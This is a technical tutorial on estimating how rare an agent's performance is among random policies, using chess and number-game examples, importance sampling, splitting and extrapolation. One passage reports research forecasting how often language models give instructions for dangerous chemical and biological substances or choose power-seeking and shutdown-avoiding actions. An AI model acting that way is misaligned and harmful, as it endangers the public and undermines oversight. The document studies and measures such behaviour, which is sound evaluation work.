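In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A single number, β, controls the most random policies in such a task. The algorithm adjusts β until the predicted policy earns the same expected utility as the system. MEG is then the smallest divergence from random play that would let a policy earn that utility. In the number game, an agent that always picks 8 has a MEG of 0.60 bits per round, equal to the lower bound above.

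MEG measures the divergence over a single run of the task, not over whole policies. The mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit but an optimization power of 2 bits, as does the agent that always names the right side of a coin. For the die, the figures are 2.58 and 15.5 bits. The divergence over a single run can't exceed the divergence over whole policies, so MEG is a lower bound on optimization power for agents that do better than random. The bound can be very loose if many different situations could arise.

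An agent that does worse than random can have a high MEG even though its optimization power is close to zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the first mouse's MEG negative. MEG would then separate the two agents in Mennen's objection, which have the same optimization power. The agent that picks 0.9 from utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 would get 0.33 bits, and the one that picks 0.1 from 0, 0.1 and 1 would get −0.33 bits because it does worse than random.

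MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. For an optimal agent, MEG was 37.8 (54.5 bits) with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They explain the fall with the same reasoning that underlies optimization power, that success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well. The slight rise from three goal squares to four doesn't fit this pattern.

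In a second test, the agent chose some of its moves at random. When it did so 10 per cent of the time, MEG was only 2.4, probably because the penalty for falling off the cliff is so large that a much more random policy could earn the same average reward. Unlike optimization power, which depends only on how the policies rank, MEG depends on the size of the rewards.

Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable for large problems. Their method can also search for the goal that best explains a system's behaviour when that goal is unknown. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This is less of a concern for a chess player, whose goal the evaluator specifies in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025)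 instead measures how fully an agent uses the abilities it has. An agent can get the maximum score on a task it performs badly, so we can infer little from the score about how rare its performance is.

### Training the most random player

For chess, an evaluator could try to train the required players by rewarding a neural network both for winning and for choosing its moves unpredictably. Repeating the training with different weights on the two rewards would show how much entropy is compatible with each rating. Against one deterministic opponent, a player that never fails and averages H bits of entropy per move gives an upper bound of 205 − 40H bits in the 40-move model, or 165 bits when H = 1.

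Such a network is safer for upper bounds than for lower ones. Any player that always meets the standard gives a valid upper bound, and better training can only tighten it. The lower bound requires the most random player at a given strength. If training finds a less random one, the divergence will be larger than D* and may exceed the true score. Because a rating describes average results against a field of opponents, calculating either bound requires measuring how varied the network's choices are across all the positions in the test games, not just those in one game.

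## Extrapolating from ordinary samples

An evaluator can also estimate a score from random choices alone, even if none of them comes close to the agent's standard. The idea is to see how quickly good results become rarer within an affordable sample and assume that they go on becoming rarer in the same way:

1. Draw as many choices from the base distribution as the budget allows, and record how well each one does.
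2. Rank them. Out of N choices, the k-th best has an estimated tail probability of k/N, or log2(N/k) bits.
3. Plot these bits against the results for the best part of the sample, and fit a line or curve.
4. Extend it to the agent's result and read off the score.

In 100 rounds of the number game, for example, an agent that always picks 8 totals 800 and scores about 64 bits. About one random run in 1,000 totals 639 or more (10 bits), and about one in 10,000 totals 657 or more (13.3 bits). A straight line through these two results rises by 0.18 bits per point and reaches only about 40 bits at 800. Fitting a bell curve to all 10,000 runs instead gives an estimate of 59 bits. The evaluator can't tell from the ten best runs which fit is right, because the bell curve's tail is almost straight over such a short range.

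The straight line also has a large random error. When the evaluator fits it to the k best results, its slope has a relative error of about 1/√k, so the error in bits grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated. With ten results and 30 bits to extrapolate, the typical error is about 9 bits. Using the best 100 runs would reduce it to about 3 bits, but the line would then follow less extreme results and reach only 34 bits.

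### Why a tail might continue

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) explains that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values tend towards one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In the Gumbel pattern, each equal improvement in the result adds roughly the same number of bits. The other two patterns cover results with a heavier tail, where large values are more common, and results with a fixed upper limit.

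The theory describes the limit as the tail threshold rises, so it does not guarantee that a line fitted at 10 bits is still accurate at 60. The bell curve belongs to the Gumbel family, but the straight line in the number game is still 24 bits too low, because the true curve steepens from 0.18 bits per point near 650 to about 0.5 near 800. Extrapolation therefore also assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the near tail, which cannot be checked from the sample.

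Knowing how the results arise can support the assumption. In the earlier example of a thousand separate games, random policies win half on average and the agent wins 600. Each policy's total is the sum of many independent results, so a bell curve is a reasonable choice. A sample of 1,000 policies would put the mean near 500 and the standard deviation near 16, which places the agent 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. This gives an estimate of 33 bits, which matches the true value. The typical error with a sample of this size is about 1.3 bits.

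### When every random player loses

A billion random policies in the 40-move chess model will almost certainly all fail. If the evaluator records only whether each policy holds, these failures all get the same score, so the sample has no upper tail to fit.

If the evaluator records how many moves each policy survives, the sample has a tail to extrapolate from. Out of a million random policies, about 86,000 survive the first move, 7,300 the second, 630 the third, 54 the fourth and 5 the fifth. Each move adds 3.54 bits, so extending a straight line to move 40 gives 142 bits. The random error is only about 0.2 bits if the evaluator estimates the slope from all the moves played.

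Extrapolation works so well here because every move in the model is equally hard. Suppose instead that ten moves are sound in each of the first 12 positions, since openings often leave more room for error, and three in each of the remaining 28. Hardly any of the million policies would get past move 12, so the sample would cover only the easy part of the game. Extending the line would give 72 bits, but the correct score is 121. Staged sampling avoids this error because it measures the later moves.

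### A test on small language models

The closest controlled test of extrapolation comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random text would make a small language model output a particular rare token (a token is a word or piece of a word). It uses three models, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives each token a number called a *logit*, and in this study it output the token with the highest logit.

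This is mathematically the same task as estimating optimization power. Random texts take the place of random policies, and the texts that produce the target token form the good set. But the study doesn't measure optimization power, because it has no agent whose result sets the standard.

Wu and Hilton obtained the reference probabilities by brute-force sampling. For each model and each of eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or English words, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs. They selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, or 17 to 30 bits. The rarest appeared only about four times, so their reference scores are uncertain by about 0.7 bits. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, in which plain sampling would usually not find a given token even once.

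Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more likely at each position. It multiplies a token's usual probability by exp(s/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here s is an estimate of how much the token raises the target's logit on average, and T controls the strength of the tilt. The method revises s after every batch of inputs.
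- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores whole texts instead of separate tokens, so it can exploit combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. It takes a random walk that changes one token at a time and favors texts in which the target's logit is high.

The other two methods extrapolate:

- *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. It treats this gap as following a bell curve and estimates how often the gap would close.
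- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) looks at the 512 numbers, called activations, from which the model calculates its logits. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

QLD saves the most when both parts contribute equally to the event. It can then detect a 30-bit event with about 2^15 inputs instead of 2^30. If only one part matters, it is no better than plain sampling. The pairing also assumes that the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.

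Wu and Hilton mainly used a scoring formula that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. A probability ten times too low costs 6.7 points, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. They also reported squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which convert to these typical errors in bits:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
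| GLD | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| QLD | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ITGIS | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| MHIS | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average, under either way of scoring. GLD was hardly better than giving every token the same probability. MHIS did best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off before matching the importance-sampling methods, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy rather than the sample size.

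Even these errors make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the reference probabilities, partly because an estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty. An evaluator scoring a chess player could not make this adjustment, because they would have no reference probabilities.

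*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a scoring formula that handles zeros without this adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often found no suitable text for the rarest tokens and returned zero, which would mean an infinite score in bits. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, so its scores in bits would be too low.

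Parulekar and Liu also combined extrapolation with staged sampling. They fitted a distribution to the activations and used splitting to measure how much of it produced the target token. Their estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. QLD still did better when the scoring formula penalized underestimates heavily.

The shape of the fitted tail mattered here too: the median loss in tuning runs was about five times as high with a bell curve as with a heavier-tailed distribution. Some of the final estimates were still far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to the random walk, an error that splitting can't correct even when it measures the fitted tail accurately.

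Extrapolation has one advantage over importance sampling in that it doesn't need to find a single success. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that output as about 2^−256. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, GLD and QLD would also work unchanged if another model generated the random text, whereas ITGIS needs every token to be independent.

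### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict how a language model would behave over far more queries than its developer could test. A small test may contain no failures, which is the same problem as a sample of chess policies that all lose. They therefore used a graded result, the *elicitation probability*: the probability that the model's answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small but measurable elicitation probability.

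One method converts each elicitation probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p), which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of 1 per cent becomes −1.5, and 99 per cent becomes 4.6. The method then plots the logarithm of the tail probability against the score, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line past the sampled scores.

One experiment used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to make a model explain how to produce the substance. It then used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast what share of the full set would raise the probability of a telltale keyword above a threshold. This share is a tail probability, so the errors convert directly to bits. The average error was 2.8 bits with 100 queries and 2.5 bits with 1,000. A bell curve fitted to all the scores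 was off by 11 to 13 bits, because small errors in the most extreme scores led to very large errors in their estimated frequency.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error on these was 3.5 bits, compared with 13.6 for the bell curve. In another test, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For harmful instructions, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten.

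These results cover deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, which extends the reach of a sample by only 10 bits. A million random chess policies reach about 20 bits, so estimating a score of 142 bits would require extrapolating over 122 bits, about 12 times as far. Jones and colleagues also found that the forecasts were slightly too high when used to choose between two models for generating queries, and that this bias grew as they extrapolated further. They expect the method to extend to much larger deployments but haven't tested this.

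*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the same kind of forecast with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. It tests the forecast over an even shorter extrapolation, using 30 per cent of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the other 70 per cent.

In chess, a policy's probability of winning against varied opponents corresponds to the elicitation probability. The opponents must be weak enough that the best random policies sometimes win, because a policy that never wins has no finite score on this scale. Against a single deterministic opponent, the evaluator would need another graded result, such as the number of moves survived.

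### Computing the average from the weights

Another approach is to calculate the probability from the structure of the system instead of sampling its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The event has a probability of 10^−18, or about 60 bits, so measuring it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, and because the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the event.

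ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of a system rather than from the assumption that a sample is representative. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of that structure, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one kind of neural network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights and applies a simple function to the results. Wu and colleagues gave the networks random weights and estimated each network's average output over random inputs. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs an input through the network:

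1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants. These are the means, the covariances (which measure how the numbers vary together) and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Use the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for the next layer, up to a chosen order, and repeat this for every layer.
3. Read off the mean of the output.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network with n units in each layer, their best method is faster than plain sampling by a factor proportional to n at the same accuracy. The result holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers, large n and a small enough error. The proof also requires the activation function in each layer to be a polynomial. Most of their experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is not a polynomial, but they expect the proof to extend to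 it.

In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of these methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the methods often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for the hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

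The method can also estimate the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output 1 if a value was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a tail probability. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples, the method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. That is about 19 bits, with an error of roughly half a bit. The method beat all the alternatives they tested down to probabilities of almost 1 in 57 million, or 26 bits.

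So far, these results depend on the weights being random. Cumulant propagation starts from a bell-shaped approximation and keeps only the simplest corrections, but training can make particular complex corrections important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the method would need extra information, updated during training, about which corrections to track. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling. ARC's current contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, still uses networks with random weights.

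Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the general conjecture is bold. It would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play. Estimating optimization power would require a further step, because the evaluator needs the share of random policies that meet the agent's standard, not one network's winning rate. The random input would be the policy itself, and the calculation would have to cover the rules of chess, the opponents' programs and the test of whether the policy did well enough. The existing results for random networks don't apply to that system because it is highly structured.

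## Checking an estimate and reporting it

An evaluator can check a score of 142 bits by finding out which way the estimation method tends to err, then running tests that would expose its likely errors. They can't confirm the score by drawing random policies until enough of them succeed.

### Which way the errors go

Plain sampling, importance sampling with a fixed proposal and splitting with fixed levels all give an estimate of p that is never negative and is correct on average. Suppose the estimate came out at 2^k times p or higher in more than 2^−k of all runs. Those runs alone would push the average above 2^k p × 2^−k = p, which is impossible. An estimate of p that is 2^k times too high gives a score that is k bits too low, so

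P(score too low by k bits or more) ≤ 2^−k.

This is Markov's inequality, and it holds for any number of draws. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) calls the logarithm of such an estimate a "stochastic lower bound" on the logarithm of the true value. The estimated score is then a stochastic upper bound on the true score.

Adding 6.6 bits to a single estimate gives an upper bound with 99 per cent confidence, because 2^−6.6 is about 1 per cent. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) shows how independent runs can tighten this bound. Each run has at most a 50 per cent chance of being too low by 1 bit or more. The chance that seven runs are all that low is at most 1 in 128, so the highest of the seven scores plus 1 bit is an upper bound with 99.2 per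 cent confidence. If the runs differ widely, the highest score may be far too high, so each run should average over many draws.

Nothing similar limits how far a score can be too high. In the chess model, a proposal that never plays one of the three sound moves overstates the score by 23 bits, however many games the evaluator runs. Grosse and colleagues explain why it is harder to rule out a score that is too high. Finding good policies is enough to show that p is large, but showing that p is small requires showing that there are no other good policies.

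Some methods lack even the one-sided guarantee. Extrapolation can err in either direction. Nested sampling is unbiased only if every replacement is an independent draw. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, it overestimated the probability too often to count as a stochastic lower bound. Importance sampling loses the guarantee if the evaluator reuses the draws that shaped the proposal. A program with a bug, or a test that passes weak policies, can also make the score far too low.

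Averaging scores instead of probabilities makes the result too high because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. If the scores from repeated runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ bits, their average is too high by about 0.35σ² bits, which is 0.35 bits when σ is 1 and 8.7 bits when σ is 5.

Averaging p corrects this only if there are enough runs. When σ is 5 bits, half of the average comes from runs at least 17 bits below the mean, and only about one run in 4,000 is that low. A few accurate runs are usually a better use of computation than many inaccurate ones.

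### Testing the method on solved cases

The first check is to run the method on a problem where the answer is known and good policies are about as rare as in the real problem. The number game can provide such a problem at any level of rarity. An agent that picks 8 in each of 230 rounds scores about 142 bits, roughly the same as holding the position in the chess model. A computer can find this score exactly by counting, round by round, how many sequences lead to each total. It tracks at most 2,071 totals, so the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

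The number game is too easy to be the only test, because a random walk can reach every good sequence through small changes. Chess endgames are more realistic. A tablebase is a database that lists the result of every position with up to seven pieces under perfect play. Let h_n(x) be the share of policies that avoid a lost position for n more moves, starting from position x against a fixed opponent. Then

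h_n(x) = average of h_{n−1}(x′) over the legal moves in x,

where x′ is the position after the move and the opponent's reply. The calculation starts from h_0 = 1 and sets h to zero wherever the tablebase lists a loss. It is exact if policies can take the move number into account, because then no position ever recurs.

The evaluator then runs the method without access to the tablebase, using the same engine, proposal and levels as in the real measurement. If the engine's blind spots inflate the score, the comparison will show by how much. Grosse and colleagues caution that success on small problems may not carry over to hard ones, so an evaluator should try endgames of several lengths and see whether the error grows.

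Solved cases can also reveal programming errors, but checking a program's parts separately may reveal more. Grosse and colleagues caught the vast majority of their bugs by checking that the conditional probabilities in their code agreed with the joint probabilities. They caught a handful by testing whole samplers and solved cases, and none by comparing different estimators. For chess, the evaluator can check that the proposal's probabilities in each position add up to 1, and recompute some importance weights from the recorded moves.

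### Repeating the run and changing the method

As in staged sampling, repeated runs that differ by more than the stated error are a warning sign, and some runs should start from good games by human players or other engines. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all miss the same part of the good set. If only one run in ten finds a large part of it, ten runs will all miss that part 35 per cent of the time, and it takes about 30 runs to bring this below 5 per cent.

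Even runs that agree completely may all share the same error. When Parulekar and Liu used splitting on small language models, repeated runs for the same token gave similar estimates, but all shared the errors of the fitted distribution.

The next step is to change the proposal or the levels, for instance by adding a second engine or defining the levels by moves survived instead of an engine's evaluation. The true score doesn't depend on either, so a large change in the estimate means at least one of the estimates is wrong.

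Comparing methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. Importance sampling with Stockfish as the proposal and splitting with levels based on Stockfish's evaluations may both miss the same sacrifices. Grosse and colleagues relay Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different algorithms can agree closely, with high confidence, and still be far from the truth. For a small problem, a solver would be a better comparison because it doesn't rely on an engine's judgement. Entropy bounds and bounds from average results are also useful, since an estimate well outside them must be wrong.

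### Bracketing the score from both sides

*Bidirectional Monte Carlo* adds a guarantee against scores that are too high. Grosse and colleagues developed it to estimate a model's *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability the model gives to some data, averaged over all settings of its parameters. Random settings rarely explain the data well, so plain sampling fails much as it does in chess.

The forward run starts with random settings and moves through many intermediate distributions towards settings that fit the data, giving an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, L. The reverse run starts with settings drawn exactly from the final distribution and moves back towards random ones, giving an unbiased estimate of 1/L, and its reciprocal is an estimate of L. By Markov's inequality, the forward run is unlikely to overestimate L by much, and the reverse run is unlikely to underestimate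 it by much. With enough computation, the two estimates of L converge.

Pass/fail levels need a different reverse run, because a policy from the good set meets every easier level too and can't reveal how many policies fail. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that includes splitting, has a version that solves this problem:

1. Draw one policy from the good set, in the proportions of the base distribution.
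2. Run splitting as usual, but reserve one place at every level for this policy. In the chess model, the reserved place at level i holds its first i moves.
3. Multiply the pass rates, counting the reserved policy among those that pass.

Let p̂ be the resulting estimate. Reserving the place makes each possible run p̂/p times as likely as in ordinary splitting. The average of 1/p̂ is therefore at most 1/p, and the chance of overstating the score by k bits or more is at most 2^−k. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the corresponding pair of bounds for the average logarithms and applies the approach to language models.

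With 1,000 games per level, ordinary splitting gives an average of 142.1 bits in the 40-move chess model, and splitting with a reserved policy gives 141.5. The exact score is 141.8. Single runs vary by about 0.9 bits, so the evaluator should do several runs with each method.

Grosse and colleagues tried the method on three statistical models, each with 50 simulated data points. The forward and reverse estimates agreed to within 1 nat (1.44 bits) every time, so the researchers could use them to judge the accuracy of other methods. On one model, three methods had large errors that stayed about the same as their running time increased a hundredfold. An estimate that has stopped changing may therefore still be far from the truth.

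The reverse guarantee depends on an exact sample from the good set, meaning a policy drawn at random from all the good ones. Suppose most good policies sacrifice a queen, and the levels wrongly exclude those policies. A random good policy will probably fail one of the levels and expose the mistake, but a good policy chosen for its solid play would pass them all.

There are several ways to get an exact sample:

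- A hit from plain sampling is one, although at 30 bits it takes about a billion draws.
- In a solved endgame, the evaluator can draw the moves one at a time, choosing each in proportion to its value of h_{n−1}.
- For a short formula, a solver can generate random solutions.
- For some models in physics, a technique called coupling from the past produces exact samples.
- In an artificial game, the evaluator can choose a random policy first and then build the game around it. In the chess model, this means making each of its moves sound and picking two other sound moves at random.

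Grosse and colleagues used the last approach. They drew parameters at random and simulated data from them, so those parameters are an exact sample from the distribution of parameters given the data.

No such sample is available for real chess. The agent's own policy is in the good set, but it was not drawn at random from that set. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, warn that results from an arbitrary starting point have no known relationship to the true error without further assumptions. They instead simulate a problem that resembles the real one, bracket the answer there, and check that forward runs on both problems level off at about the same rate. They acknowledge that this comparison is heuristic, but it exposed a bug in WebPPL, one of the two programming systems they tested.

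For chess, the evaluator could build an artificial game with the same length and roughly the same number of sound moves at each stage. If the two estimates differed widely on the artificial game, that would be a reason to distrust the method on real chess. Close agreement would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, since real games may contain traps that the artificial one lacks.

### Noisy win rates

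These checks don't help if the evaluator applies the wrong standard. A winning rate w measured over n independent games has a typical error of √(w(1 − w)/n), or about 5 percentage points for 100 games when w is near one half.

An error of that size in the agent's own rate can change the score greatly. In the example of a thousand separate games, a random policy wins half on average, and an agent that wins 60 per cent scores 33 bits. If the evaluator tests the agent on only 100 of the games, the measured rate could easily be 55 or 65 per cent, which would give a score of 10 or 70 bits.

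Errors in the random policies' results bias the estimate even if the agent's rate is exactly right. Policies slightly below the standard are far more common than policies above it, so many more pass by good luck than fail by bad luck. The table shows this bias in the same example if the evaluator tests each policy on games drawn at random from the field and sets the standard at 60 per cent.

| Games per policy | Estimated score (bits) |
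|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 33 |

If the win rates of random policies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, keeping this bias below about 1 bit takes roughly S × w(1 − w)/τ² games per policy, where S is the score in bits. Here τ is 1.6 percentage points, so each policy needs about 33,000 games. Markov's inequality doesn't guard against this bias, because the method correctly estimates how many policies pass a noisy test.

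The best remedy is to have the agent play the same fixed set of games recommended for staged sampling. In the example, playing each of the thousand games once gives every policy's exact result, and the score then describes performance on those games. If there are too many games to play them all, the evaluator should also calculate the score at both ends of the confidence interval for the agent's rate.

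### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of p is zero | The proposal is too weak, or the levels are too far apart | Use a stronger proposal or more levels; don't report an infinite score |
| One weight dominates | The proposal neglects some sound moves | Spread its probability more evenly |
| Repeated runs disagree | Each run finds a different part of the good set | Use larger samples and average p |
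| A new proposal lowers the score | The old one missed good policies | Combine the proposals and run again |
| Known good games fail a level | The level excludes part of the good set | Loosen or redefine the level |
| Successful policies do worse in new games | Lucky policies passed the test | Use a fixed set of games or longer matches |
| Forward and reverse estimates stay apart | The samples are too small, or the random walk is too short | Increase both |
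| A lower bound exceeds an upper bound | The program has a bug, or the bounds use different standards | Check the settings, then test on solved cases |

### What to report

A score in bits means little without the settings behind it. An evaluator should state:

- **Choices:** whether they are actions, sequences or policies, and how long the task lasts.
- **Baseline:** the exact rule for drawing a random choice.
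- **Standard:** the result that counts as doing at least as well as the agent, and how precisely the evaluator measured the agent's result.
- **Opponents:** the programs, their settings and the openings.
- **Method:** the proposal or levels, and the checks.
- **Computation:** the number of games in the measurement and, separately, the computing power available to the agent.
- **Error:** the random error in bits, along with any likely bias and its direction.
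- **Status:** whether the figure is an estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound, and the confidence level of any bound.

Parulekar and Liu make the last distinction for their own method, describing its results as diagnostic evidence and not as certified bounds. For the 40-move chess model, a report with typical results would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choices | Policies that fix one move for each position; one game of 40 moves |
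| Baseline | One of 35 legal moves, drawn uniformly and independently for each position |
| Standard | Hold the position for all 40 moves, as the agent did; the result is pass or fail, with no measurement error |
| Opponents | One deterministic opponent that punishes every unsound move |
| Method | Importance sampling; the proposal plays each of the three sound moves 30 per cent of the time |
| Computation | 10,000 games, of which 148 succeeded; the model does not specify the agent's computing power |
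| Score | 141.8 bits |
| Random error | 0.12 bits (one standard error) |
| Likely bias | None, because the proposal can play every sound move |
| Status | Estimate; upper bound of about 143.3 bits with 99 per cent confidence, from seven batches of games |
| Checks | Splitting averages 142.1 bits, or 141.5 with a reserved policy; the exact score is 40 × log2(35/3) = 141.8 bits |
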